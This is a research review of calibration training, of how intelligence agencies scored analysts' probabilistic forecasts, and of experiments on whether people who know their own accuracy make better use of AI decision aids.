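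The readers had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. They were on average about 73 percent confident in whichever answer they favored, while the others were about 78 percent confident. Friedman attributes 91 percent of the improvement to this added caution, with a margin of error from 65 to 148 percent, so caution may well account for all of it.

The officials learned about other people's errors before making any judgments and received their own results only after the survey, so this was not calibration training in the sense of the previous section. The experiment shows that a general warning can shift the confidence of a large group, at least for the length of a survey. Friedman did not retest the officials, and suggests that people may be unusually receptive to such advice while they are on a course.

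Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the before-and-after comparison of the Canadian analysts. Friedman cites that comparison as showing that a video course significantly improved analysts' accuracy. Kelly and Mandel's own results were less favorable, since they found better calibration on only one of two tasks and no increase in the share of true-or-false questions answered correctly.

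Caution also has limits. The statements given a 90 percent chance, of which 57 percent were true, have a Brier score of 0.354. Had the officials said 57 percent instead, they would have been perfectly calibrated on those statements and scored 0.245. That is a big improvement, but it is only very slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by declaring ignorance and answering 50 percent every time. Friedman advises treating outcomes that seem likely as having a chance closer to 60 percent than to 90. But a commander who hears "60 percent" from every adviser on every question still can't tell which claims to act on.

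### The same shift in two groups

Suppose two teams of analysts each answer 100 true-or-false questions and state 80 percent confidence in every answer. The first team gets 70 right, so it is overconfident, while the second gets 90 right, so it is underconfident. Both then take a course that leads them to say 70 percent instead of 80. The table also shows what would happen if they instead learned which of their answers were more likely to be wrong.

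| | Brier score before | After lowering all confidence to 70% | After learning which answers are shaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team (70% right) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Second team (90% right) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Lowering confidence improves the first team's Brier score by 0.01 and worsens the second team's by 0.03. The loss is larger because the Brier score squares each error. The first team closes a gap of 10 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, while the second team's gap widens from 10 points to 20. If the teams were the same size, sending both on the course would leave their organization worse off overall.

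The last column assumes that each team learns to sort its answers into two halves. The first team gets 90 percent right in one half and 50 percent in the other, the second team gets 100 percent and 80 percent, and each states those figures as its confidence. Both teams' scores improve, although neither answers more questions correctly. Better discrimination helps whether a group was overconfident or underconfident, whereas a bias shift helps only if it goes in the right direction and not too far.

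Evaluations of other kinds of training often confuse better judgment with less confidence. The *Bad News* game, which more than a million people have played, teaches players to recognize misinformation by having them spread it. Early evaluations counted the game as a success because players rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of the available data that measured discrimination separately from general suspicion. In all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of headlines in general but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

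One of the two exceptions, an Indian study of 1,002 people, found a clear improvement in discrimination. But everyone in it saw one set of headlines before the game and a second set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier to sort. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, about half of whom saw the sets in the opposite order, and found no improvement.

Feedback may reduce the shift towards suspicion. In one earlier experiment that Seabrooke and colleagues list, all 2,558 participants played the game, and some then did exercises with feedback. The shift was less than half as large among those who did the exercises. They also became very slightly better at discrimination, which the game alone usually doesn't change.

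Psychologists have also tried to train people directly to tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2021) re-examined the best-known success, a 2019 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues. According to their abstract, people in that experiment made visual judgments over hundreds of trials and several sessions and were paid based on how they reported their confidence. Their confidence became a better guide to which judgments were right. When Rouy and colleagues corrected two flaws in the design, they found moderate evidence that the training had no such effect.

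### Training officers to trust an aid less

An officer who only becomes warier of AI has not learned to rely on it appropriately, but her scores may still rise for the same reason the first team's did.

Suppose two staffs use AI aids on yes-or-no questions, and each staff disagrees with its aid 100 times. In those cases, the first staff's aid is right 40 times and the staff 60, while the second staff's aid is right 70 times and the staff 30. Each staff accepts its aid's answer in 80 of the 100 cases, but neither can tell good advice from bad, so the choice of cases is effectively random. On average, the first staff will end up with 44 right answers and the second with 62.

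Both staffs then go through an exercise full of vivid AI failures, after which they accept only 60 answers in 100. The first staff improves from 44 right to 48, and the second drops from 62 to 54. An evaluator would report that the exercise had taught officers to oversee AI if they tested only the first staff, or to reject good advice if they tested only the second. If the second staff had kept accepting 80 answers but had learned to override only wrong ones, it would have been right 90 times.

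The two staffs could be the same people a few months apart. A software update that made the aid more accurate would turn the first situation into the second, and wariness that had been useful would become harmful. Training officers to trust an aid more would create the opposite risk, that they would rely on it too much when it became less accurate or was used in unfamiliar conditions.

Real users of AI can show the same pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right three times in four. The way the advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. In one version they followed 77 percent of the correct advice instead of 68 percent, but overrode only 35 percent of the incorrect advice instead of 44 percent. An evaluation of training for AI users therefore has to count both the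 incorrect advice they follow and the correct advice they override. It should also include people who start out accepting too much advice and people who start out overriding too much.

### When a bias shift is worth having

A bias shift can still be useful. If an organization knows which way its people err, and the error is stable, moving everyone in the other direction is easy and effective. Friedman's officials are a good example. All 19 cohorts over eight years were overconfident, and 96 percent of the officials would have scored better by attaching less certainty to every judgment. They were overconfident about current facts and even more so about future events, and they remained overconfident when they used phrases such as "almost certain" instead of numbers. Because the error was so consistent and the correction so small, a two-minute warning was unlikely to overshoot. Kelly and Mandel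 accept that training which lowers confidence may be right for experts known to be overconfident, and add that an organization may have reason to care more about one kind of error than the other.

A warning can also help users of an AI aid when the direction of error is clear. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to diagnose a fictitious disease by judging which of two colors of cell was more common in a tissue sample. An AI aid gave them advice that was wrong in a consistent way. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that the aid was wrong 20 percent of the time were less inclined to follow its bad advice than those told that it was right 80 percent of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. People can do this task well without help, so they risked little by trusting the aid less. In a third experiment,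 even warned participants made more errors with the aid than people who worked without it.

That is close to the ideal case for a warning, because the users were better than the aid. If an aid outperforms its users on most cases, the same warning could do harm, and Vicente and Matute note that people who see an AI system fail early may become too reluctant to use it. A trainer would first have to find out whether the officers tend to accept or override each aid's advice.

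Even groups that do similar work can misjudge their confidence in opposite directions. Canadian analysts' real forecasts have tended to be underconfident, whereas the officials Friedman studied were far too confident. Friedman suggests that analysts' organizations may curb their natural overconfidence and even overcorrect it. If so, a warning against overconfidence that suits an officer answering a survey alone could be wrong for the same officer after her draft has been through several rounds of review.

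Personal feedback has an advantage here because it can raise one person's confidence and lower another's. In the first experiment in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people had to remember where to drag certain numbered circles on a screen, and most underestimated how well they would do. Some predicted their score before each of five practice trials and then learned their actual score. Before the main task, these people expected to get 59 percent right on average, compared with 47 percent among those who had practiced without predictions or feedback. Their expectations were typically too high or too low by 16 percentage points, compared with 26 for the other group. Unlike the analysts, they received feedback on the same task they were about to perform.

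## What happened when intelligence agencies scored their analysts' judgments?

Those training studies mostly used questions whose answers a researcher could look up. An agency that wants to score its analysts' everyday work can't do that. It has to turn phrases such as "fairly likely" into probabilities, word each forecast so that people will later agree on whether it came true, keep a record, and check it months or years later. Agencies have seldom done all of this. In the few records that exist, analysts' scores range from excellent to no better than they would get by answering 50 percent every time. The choice and wording of the questions probably explain part of the difference.

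### Sherman Kent and the words for probability

In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, the American agencies' joint assessment for senior officials, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent helped produce it and later headed the board responsible for such estimates. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls that a State Department official soon asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 percent, and the official was startled because he had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

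Because the attack never happened, a forecast of 20 percent would have scored 0.04 on the Brier scale, Kent's 65 percent 0.42, and 80 percent 0.64. The same sentence could therefore count as a very good forecast or a very bad one, depending on which probability it was taken to mean.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied a few phrases to numbers.

| Phrase | Chance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
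| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

They reserved "possible" for events on which nobody could put odds, and they banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". Some officials pinned the table to their office walls. Others laughed at it, and a group Kent called the "poets" objected that it gave language a false precision. Kent gave up trying to have the table printed in every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

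Kent's office also tried to check its past estimates. Between 1955 and 1962 the American agencies produced nearly 150 "validity studies" comparing estimates with later events. The verdicts were phrases such as "substantially correct" rather than percentages, and they apparently followed no common standard. Kent was relieved when the program lapsed.

### Six years of Canadian forecasts

A Canadian unit came much closer to keeping a scorable record. The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes strategic assessments for senior Canadian government officials. From March 2005 to December 2011, the 15 analysts in its Middle East and Africa division worked with numerical probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored the analysts' forecasts in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*.

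The analysts first separated their unconditional forecasts from conditional ones ("if X happens, Y is likely") and from explanations of past or current events. Their manager reviewed the sorting and made the final decision. In the internal version of a report, most unconditional forecasts had a numerical probability, chosen from a nine-point scale running from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10. For example, one forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The finished reports left the numbers out.

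Two experts from outside the division then determined what had happened. Each coded a different set of forecasts, but as a check both also coded the same 50, and they agreed on 90 percent of those. Many judgments were dropped along the way.

| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
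| Forecasts scored, after removing team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

Only 39 percent of the judgments received a score. Of the rest, 372 went unscored because they used words such as "could" and "might", and another 381 because their outcomes were unclear.

The scored forecasts were very good. In 94 percent of them, the analysts were on the right side of 50 percent. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. The forecasts left out of the scoring might have been the bad ones, so Mandel and Barnes added them back under unfavorable assumptions. The Brier score was still good, rising to 0.097 when they treated every vaguely worded forecast as a 50 percent chance and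 to 0.090 when they gave the unclear outcomes partial values.

The analysts' main fault was that they were underconfident, by about 8 percentage points on average. They were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts learn to be cautious because they have to defend every draft to managers and skeptical readers.

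Mandel and Barnes then calculated how much a mechanical correction would have helped. They replaced each forecast *f* with

*t* = *f*ᵃ ÷ (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

and found that calibration was best when *a* was 2.2. This formula leaves 50 percent unchanged and pushes everything else towards 0 or 100, so that 75 percent becomes 92. To make the correction usable, they rounded the results to the division's own scale, on which 75 percent became 90 and 90 percent became certainty. The typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

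This was a bias shift, this time towards more confidence, and the researchers applied it to old forecasts whose outcomes were already known. They also tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to choose it, which makes it look better than it would on new ones. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own records. Policymakers who know a source is too cautious may also be adjusting for that themselves, they add, in which case its forecasts would be corrected twice. They suggest that regular feedback could encourage analysts to make bolder forecasts, but they did not test this, so their study measures how accurate the analysts were without showing whether scoring makes analysts more accurate.

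In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts and converted verbal probabilities into numbers. They could code only 2,013 of the forecasts. These again showed good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found no sign that easy topics were the main reason for the good results.

### American reports and a prediction market

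American reports from about the same time scored much worse. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Experts from several agencies had written the reports, and none of these forecasts included a numerical probability. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and stated what probability each forecast implied. Where at least two readers judged the same question, their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more in 22 of 83 cases, the same problem Kent had identified sixty years earlier.

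Stastny and Lehner also had to turn loose statements into questions with definite answers. Their fictional example starts with a report's warning that a country is at greater risk of "widespread internal violence" and that two groups might clash. They turn this into a question about whether the groups will fight before a set date, with at least 100 deaths within a week and at least ten on each side. Further rules define who counts as a member of each group and specify which news sources will be used to resolve the question. They left 28 of the 99 questions vague, closer to the reports' language, and the administrators still resolved them all.

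Thousands of intelligence staff could also forecast the same questions on a prediction market on a classified government network. They could trade shares in possible outcomes using points instead of money, and the price of a share served as the group's probability. The market's probabilities missed the outcome by an average of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the readers' interpretations of the reports. Market users had more recent news, but Stastny and Lehner credit the method for the market's lead because the lead was smaller on questions posted long after the report, when extra news should have helped most.

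Mandel (2019) disputes this in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. The five readers had also given their own forecasts before and after reading each report, and he compared all the Brier scores.

| Source of the probability | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.252 |
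| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |

Individual analysts working alone did about as well as the market. Mandel also found that readers' interpretations were strongly correlated with their own prior opinions, and he doubts that the interpretations measured the reports at all. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because two sets of forecasts about the same events should be correlated even if readers interpreted the reports perfectly. Stastny and Lehner defend their method by arguing that it judged the reports as analysts normally write them. Mandel's table still undermines the claim that a crowd made the market accurate.

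Neither the market nor the reports did well. According to Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures, only 18 of the 99 events happened. Giving every event a probability of zero would have produced an average error of 0.18, lower than the market's. Stastny and Lehner suspect that their questions were unusually hard. The way they made vague statements precise may also have contributed to the poor results. A clash that kills 100 people in a week is rarer than "widespread violence", and a reader influenced by the report's worried tone will give it too high a probability. The Canadian experts, by contrast, scored analysts on forecasts the analysts had worded themselves.

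### Cold War estimates that improved

Miller (2021) asked whether American agencies got better over time at judging which countries wanted nuclear weapons. He scored 199 judgments from National Intelligence Estimates issued between 1957 and 1966, and close to 80 percent were correct. *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* gives the underlying counts.

| | Judgments | Analysts right | Right by always saying a country did not want the bomb |
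|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 49% | 58% |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 87% | 64% |

In the 1950s the analysts expected countries almost everywhere to seek nuclear weapons, including Belgium, Canada and Sweden, and they would have been more accurate if they had never predicted it. Later they predicted it for far fewer countries, and the error rate among their predictions that a country would abstain fell from 36 percent to 12 percent. They had become better at distinguishing countries that wanted weapons from those that didn't, since another shift in bias alone should have made them miss more of the countries that did.

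Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures, and tests several other explanations. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson gave the subject more attention than Eisenhower had, but accuracy had already risen by 1960, before either took office. American spy satellites began operating in 1959, but the estimates improved most for the European allies and Japan, and the satellites concentrated on other countries. The analysts did not become vaguer either. Miller excluded 54 further judgments because they were too vague to test, and the proportion of these was slightly lower in the 1960s.

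Nobody gave these analysts Brier scores, so the case shows that an agency can learn from its mistakes without them. The validity studies done in those years may have helped, but we can't tell from the timing alone.

### Tournaments and markets inside government

A forecasting tournament run by the American research agency behind the Good Judgment Project showed that large-scale scoring is practical. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers two years of the tournament, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. Some participants forecast consistently better than others. But they were volunteers answering questions written for a contest. The classified prediction market was a rare attempt to bring such methods into the agencies.

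Several hundred analysts used the market regularly, but policymakers showed less interest. When Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed officials about the obstacles to adopting such forecasting platforms, the officials described bureaucratic politics, decision-makers who did not want probability estimates, and a lack of knowledge about how accurate the platforms could be. Public controversy had stopped an earlier American project, the Policy Analysis Market. According to Mandel, the Pentagon's research agency canceled it a day after announcing it.

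The British government launched a forecasting tournament called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that in about its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. They could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes anonymous forecasts, seminars on the topics and votes for helpful comments. Because the ranking only compares forecasters on the site with one another, it cannot show whether the site is more accurate than ordinary British intelligence assessments.

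About 200 people took part regularly each month, and the average user made fewer than eight forecasts in the year. Estimating one person's calibration takes about 100 judgments, so the site could not have given most users much calibration training.

It is unclear which of these programs are still active in late 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration* lists questions that the British program ran jointly with INFER, an American forecasting platform. Those questions closed in January 2024. The listing is still online, but it does not show that either program still sets questions for government analysts.

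### Why routine scoring remained rare

Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy, helped run the validity studies and came to think a full audit would be pointless. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, he estimated that there were about 25,000 judgments to check. Many were conditional or buried in subordinate clauses. Others were so easy to get right that they would inflate the average, which he compared to a major-league baseball team's average against amateurs.

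Sampling deals with the first problem, since two people were enough to code the Canadian outcomes. Grading the questions by difficulty helps with the other. Mandel and Barnes had experts mark each forecast as easier or harder, and the analysts discriminated well on both kinds. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Assessing estimative accuracy*, argue more generally that scoring is more feasible and more desirable than most people in the field assume.

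Vague wording is the most common obstacle to scoring, and the agencies could remove it themselves. It made about a fifth of the nuclear judgments untestable. Mandel and Barnes point out in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* that language too imprecise to score is probably also hard for policymakers to interpret. If so, rewriting forecasts so that they can be scored should also make them clearer to readers. Kent's poets would object that a number can imply more knowledge than the analyst has.

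Outcomes can also be secret, late or disputed. Stastny and Lehner largely avoided this difficulty by writing rules in advance, and had to discard only two questions as unresolvable. But an agency that scores only the questions it can settle from news reports may leave out the secret matters it exists to investigate. Smith raised a harder objection, that a government may act on a warning and prevent the event, which makes the warning look wrong. Excluding such cases protects the analyst from an unfair score, but removes some of the most useful forecasts from the record.

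Fear of blame also discourages agencies from keeping score. Mandel and Barnes mention apprehension about what a scorecard might reveal, and describe agencies that swing between avoiding false alarms and avoiding missed threats, depending on which they last got wrong. They argue that a long record protects analysts from such blame. Friedman explains in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that a single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong, so judging accuracy requires a large set of forecasts.

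Many analysts also doubt that accuracy captures what they contribute. Stastny and Lehner found some support for this in their data. In 37 cases, a reader revised a forecast in the opposite direction to the one a report implied, and 32 of those revisions improved accuracy. The report's explanation had evidently helped these readers even though its forecast had not. Stastny and Lehner therefore suggest using crowds to forecast what will happen and written analysis to explain why. Accuracy scores can still be useful, but they need not be the only measure of an analyst's work.

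### What made scoring acceptable

The programs that agencies accepted posed little risk to individuals. The Canadian division kept its numbers out of finished reports, and the published study gave results for groups of analysts, not named people. Cosmic Bazaar let people forecast anonymously, while users of the American market staked only points and chose which questions to answer. But volunteers who pick their own questions may be better forecasters than their colleagues, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the rest of the staff would do.

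Scoring also required rules agreed on before the outcome was known, and someone other than the forecaster to apply them. The Canadian study used outside coders, and the market had administrators. Even then, accurate scores changed little unless a manager or policymaker wanted them. The Canadian recalibration was only a proposal, and American officials uninterested in probabilities had little reason to consult a market that produced them.

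An exercise that scored officers' use of an AI aid would avoid some of these difficulties. Its designers could choose cases with known answers, and software could record each decision to accept or override the aid, so nobody would have to interpret a phrase or wait a year for the outcome. But officers would still worry that a poor score might reach the people who decide on promotions. If taking part were voluntary, those who most needed the practice might stay away. Commanders would also have to set aside time for each officer to make dozens of scored decisions, more than the handful of forecasts a typical user of Cosmic Bazaar made in a year.

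## Do people who know their own accuracy make better use of an AI aid?

The simplest way to apply calibration training to AI aids would be to leave the training unchanged. Officers would learn how often their own answers are right, and would then presumably defer to an aid that is right more often. Researchers have tested parts of this idea since 2005. Overconfident people tend to ignore good advice, and in one experiment, feedback on their own record made people consult an aid more. But there is little evidence that knowing their own accuracy helps people tell an aid's good advice from its bad advice.

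### An equation that students ignored

Professionals neglected statistical aids long before modern AI. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) describe an emergency room that had an accurate equation for detecting heart disease. Once its use became voluntary, doctors applied it to only 2.8 percent of patients. They also describe a 1986 experiment in which, for each of 19 seasons, people picked which of three baseball players had won an award. The experimenters told them that choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75 percent of the time. Those who knew more about baseball followed this rule less often, felt more confident and got fewer answers right.

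Sieck and Arkes suspected that overconfidence caused the neglect, and tried to reduce it. Their participants played a new lawyer predicting whether prospective jurors would let terminally ill patients end their own lives. For each juror they saw five facts, such as age, political party and attendance at religious services. The jurors were real respondents to an American survey, so the right answers were known. Participants could click a button to see an equation's prediction and its probability of being right. The instructions explained that the equation had been right 77 percent of the time for the people whose answers were used to build it, and might do slightly worse with new people. It was right 74 percent of the time with new people.

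In the first experiment, 114 students judged a block of 120 jurors and then a block of 60. Some learned each juror's real answer during the first block, but this outcome feedback made them neither less overconfident nor more accurate in the second. Students who could consult the equation did so for well under half of the jurors and got 65 percent right. They would have got about 70 percent right by using only the juror's opinion of premarital sex.

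Afterwards, Sieck and Arkes asked the students how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had received feedback guessed 49 percent on average, and the others guessed 61 percent. The true figure was about 25 percent in both groups.

The second experiment, with 148 paid participants, added calibration feedback. Participants saw a bar graph comparing their average confidence with the percentage they had got right, and had to say whether it showed overconfidence, underconfidence or neither. Their overconfidence did not fall. Under another instruction, some participants had to say after every 40 jurors whether they had been right at least half the time when they differed from the equation. They later consulted the equation more often and had better Brier scores, but were no less overconfident. Sieck and Arkes suggest that checking the equation so often may simply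 have made it more familiar.

The third experiment, with 75 students, made the feedback harder to ignore. After 60 jurors, each student in one group saw a graph of their record. They then had to enter their average confidence and percentage right from memory, and state how much they should raise or lower their confidence. The computer did not let them continue until every entry was correct, and the equation became available only after that. Stone and Opel's students did something similar when they had to repeat their advice aloud.

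| Judgments after the equation became available | No feedback | Feedback students had to work through |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Agreed with the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Answers right | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |

This is the most direct evidence that calibration feedback can increase reliance on an aid. The students received the feedback before they saw the equation, so they could not have learned anything about the equation from it. Average confidence was the same in both groups, and overconfidence fell from 10 percentage points to 6 because accuracy rose. Sieck and Arkes had expected this, since students who consult the equation more may also adopt its confidence. In a separate check without the equation, the same feedback lowered confidence from about 75 percent to 71 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

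However, the equation was more accurate than the students, so any increase in reliance was likely to help. Feedback led students to reject the equation's answers less often, but they do not seem to have learned which ones to reject. If the equation was right for 74 percent of these jurors, students in both groups must have been right in about 27 percent of their disagreements with it, compared with 26 percent if they had chosen at random which answers to reject. With an aid that was usually wrong when it differed from its users, the same change in behavior would have lowered their scores.

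The students also did not learn how often they had been wrong when they disagreed with the aid. Those who had worked through the feedback still believed they had been right in 54 percent of those cases.

### Who gains most from AI

People differ in calibration even without training, so researchers can also test whether well-calibrated people gain more from an aid. In *The ABC’s of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 people 160 photographs each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI aid's estimate. The aid was more accurate than about 94 percent of people working alone. Nobody received feedback, and the researchers used the photographs without AI advice to measure each person's own accuracy and calibration.

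The aid raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5 percent. People who were less accurate on their own gained more, as did people whose average confidence was closer to the percentage they got right. The table shows the gains that the published estimates imply for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure. A person one standard deviation above average does better than about five people in six.

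| Percentage points gained from the AI | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate alone | 7 | 10 |
| More accurate alone | 3 | 5 |

Overconfident and underconfident people did relatively badly on different photographs. More confident people did so where the AI was right, presumably because they held on to their own wrong answers, and less confident people did so where it was wrong. Among people who never saw the AI's advice and were equally accurate on the photographs used to measure skill, the better calibrated were no more accurate on the remaining photographs. This makes it more likely that calibration helped people use the advice, and was not merely a sign of greater skill.

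But Caplin and colleagues did not train anyone, and they leave open whether training would produce the same benefit. Well-calibrated people may also be more careful or more willing to take advice, which could explain the benefit. Controlling for scores on a reasoning test hardly changed the result, but the test does not measure those traits.

The conditions also favored good use of the aid. It showed a separate probability for each photograph, and these probabilities were well calibrated, as the instructions explained. A user who knew her own accuracy could therefore compare her confidence with the aid's probability for each photograph. Even so, 68 percent of the people who had the aid did worse than they would have by always following it.

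Skilled professionals can also fail to make good use of an AI aid. In an earlier experiment with radiologists, on which Caplin and colleagues modeled theirs, the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the doctors, but its help did not improve their performance. They took its predictions into account but combined them incorrectly with their own judgment.

Caplin and colleagues estimated what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated. Without AI, the gap in accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 5.8 percentage points. AI reduced it to 3.9, and they calculate that perfect calibration would reduce it to 2.3. The people with the most to gain from the aid also tended to be the worst calibrated, so they would benefit most from a correction. The 2.3 figure is a projection from differences between people, and no known training makes everyone perfectly calibrated.

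### Calibrating people before they use the aid

Ma and colleagues did try training. In their three studies, people read a short profile of someone, with details such as age, education and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first study, of 94 people, those who were worse calibrated were wrong more often, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

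The second study compared three ways of improving calibration among 241 people who worked without AI. One group had to think of reasons why each answer might be wrong, another staked coins on their answers, and a third practiced with feedback. After each practice case, the feedback group saw the right answer and whether their confidence had been too high or too low. They then saw a summary and a calibration graph. Thinking of reasons and practicing with feedback improved calibration, but staking coins did not. People found thinking of reasons mentally demanding, so Ma and colleagues chose feedback for the final study.

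That study had 117 participants, and about half of them went through the feedback session. Everyone then judged 20 profiles with an AI that was right about 15 of them and displayed its confidence. When people with feedback disagreed with the AI, they sided with the more confident judgment, their own or the AI's, more often than people without it. They were also less likely to end up wrong when the AI was right, but not when the AI was wrong.

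Siding with the more confident party is sensible, but it works only if each party's confidence matches its accuracy. People with feedback made fewer errors than the others when the AI had high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, but more errors when it had high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend making sure an AI's confidence is well calibrated before calibrating its users.

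It is doubtful that better self-knowledge caused the gains in this study. The feedback session showed people the right answers to practice cases, so it also taught them the task. Before they saw any advice, they were already right 78 percent of the time, more often than the AI. The study's measure of under-reliance counts every case in which the AI was right and the person's final answer was wrong. People who get better at the task therefore score better on this measure even if they treat advice as they did before. A stricter measure, which counts only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, showed no significant improvement.

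### Correcting people who overrate themselves

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) focused on people who overestimate their own ability. In the study, 249 people answered difficult multiple-choice questions in logical reasoning, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. After six questions, of which the AI got four right, participants estimated how many they had got right.

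The 101 people who overestimated their own accuracy had adopted the AI's answer in 32 percent of their disagreements with it, compared with 53 percent for people who estimated correctly. The overestimators were also the least accurate group, getting 45 percent of answers right. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance. But rejecting good advice could also cause the overestimation, because it lowers a person's score and so makes any given estimate more likely to be too high.

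About half of the participants then took a four-question tutorial, which showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. The others answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone then answered six more questions with the AI's help. The table shows the results for people who took the tutorial and had misjudged their first score.

| Before and after the tutorial | People who had overrated themselves | People who had underrated themselves |
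|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Right after first disagreeing with the AI | 27% → 41% | 68% → 44% |

On these figures, the tutorial helped overconfident people a little but seriously harmed underconfident people. He et al. suggest that some underconfident people finished the tutorial thinking they were better than the AI. The AI got two of the four tutorial questions wrong, which may also have made people less willing to rely on it.

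But much of this pattern could be due to chance. A score out of six depends heavily on luck, and people who were lucky are more likely to have underestimated their score. Their next score will probably be lower with or without a tutorial, while people who were unlucky will probably score higher. The same problem affects the finding that the tutorial improved self-assessment. People misjudged their scores by 1.1 questions on average after the tutorial, down from 1.7 before it, but this calculation left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right.

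We can avoid this problem by comparing everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't. On the last six questions, He and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in accuracy or reliance. The tutorial may have had effects too small to detect, but the experiment gives no good reason to expect that correcting people's view of their own accuracy will improve their use of AI.

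### How an AI aid changes its users' confidence

An AI aid can also change people's confidence in their own judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to make the same kind of income predictions in three rounds of 40. They worked alone in the first and third rounds. In the second, they saw the predictions of an AI that was right 80 percent of the time and displayed an average confidence of just over 80 percent.

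People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's during the second round and was still closer in the third than at the start. Their accuracy did not change. This was true whether the AI advised them, the more confident of the two decided, or people only watched the AI decide.

People working alone were right only 64 percent of the time. The AI's confidence matched its own accuracy, but a person who adopted that confidence would be overconfident by 16 percentage points. According to the summary in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, most people were overconfident to begin with and became worse calibrated. An officer could leave calibration training with a realistic view of her own judgment and gradually lose it by working with a more accurate AI.

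Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, and this outcome feedback made their confidence move less towards the AI's. By the third round, their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Feedback that fails to correct overconfidence, as in the experiments by Sieck and Arkes, may still help to prevent this drift.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports an attempt to make the same influence useful. Its 300 novices first judged 100 images of white blood cells and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100, and after each judgment they saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 94 percent of the time. Finally, they judged new images without the AI or feedback.

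The researchers displayed one model's predictions in three ways. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy because it had learned from human probability judgments. Another group saw probabilities corrected to match the model's accuracy, so they were usually close to 0 or 100 percent. The third group saw only whether the model classified each cell as cancerous.

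Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' error hardly changed. When they gave a cell a 90 percent chance of being cancerous, the real chance was roughly two in three before they saw the AI's predictions and about three in four afterwards.

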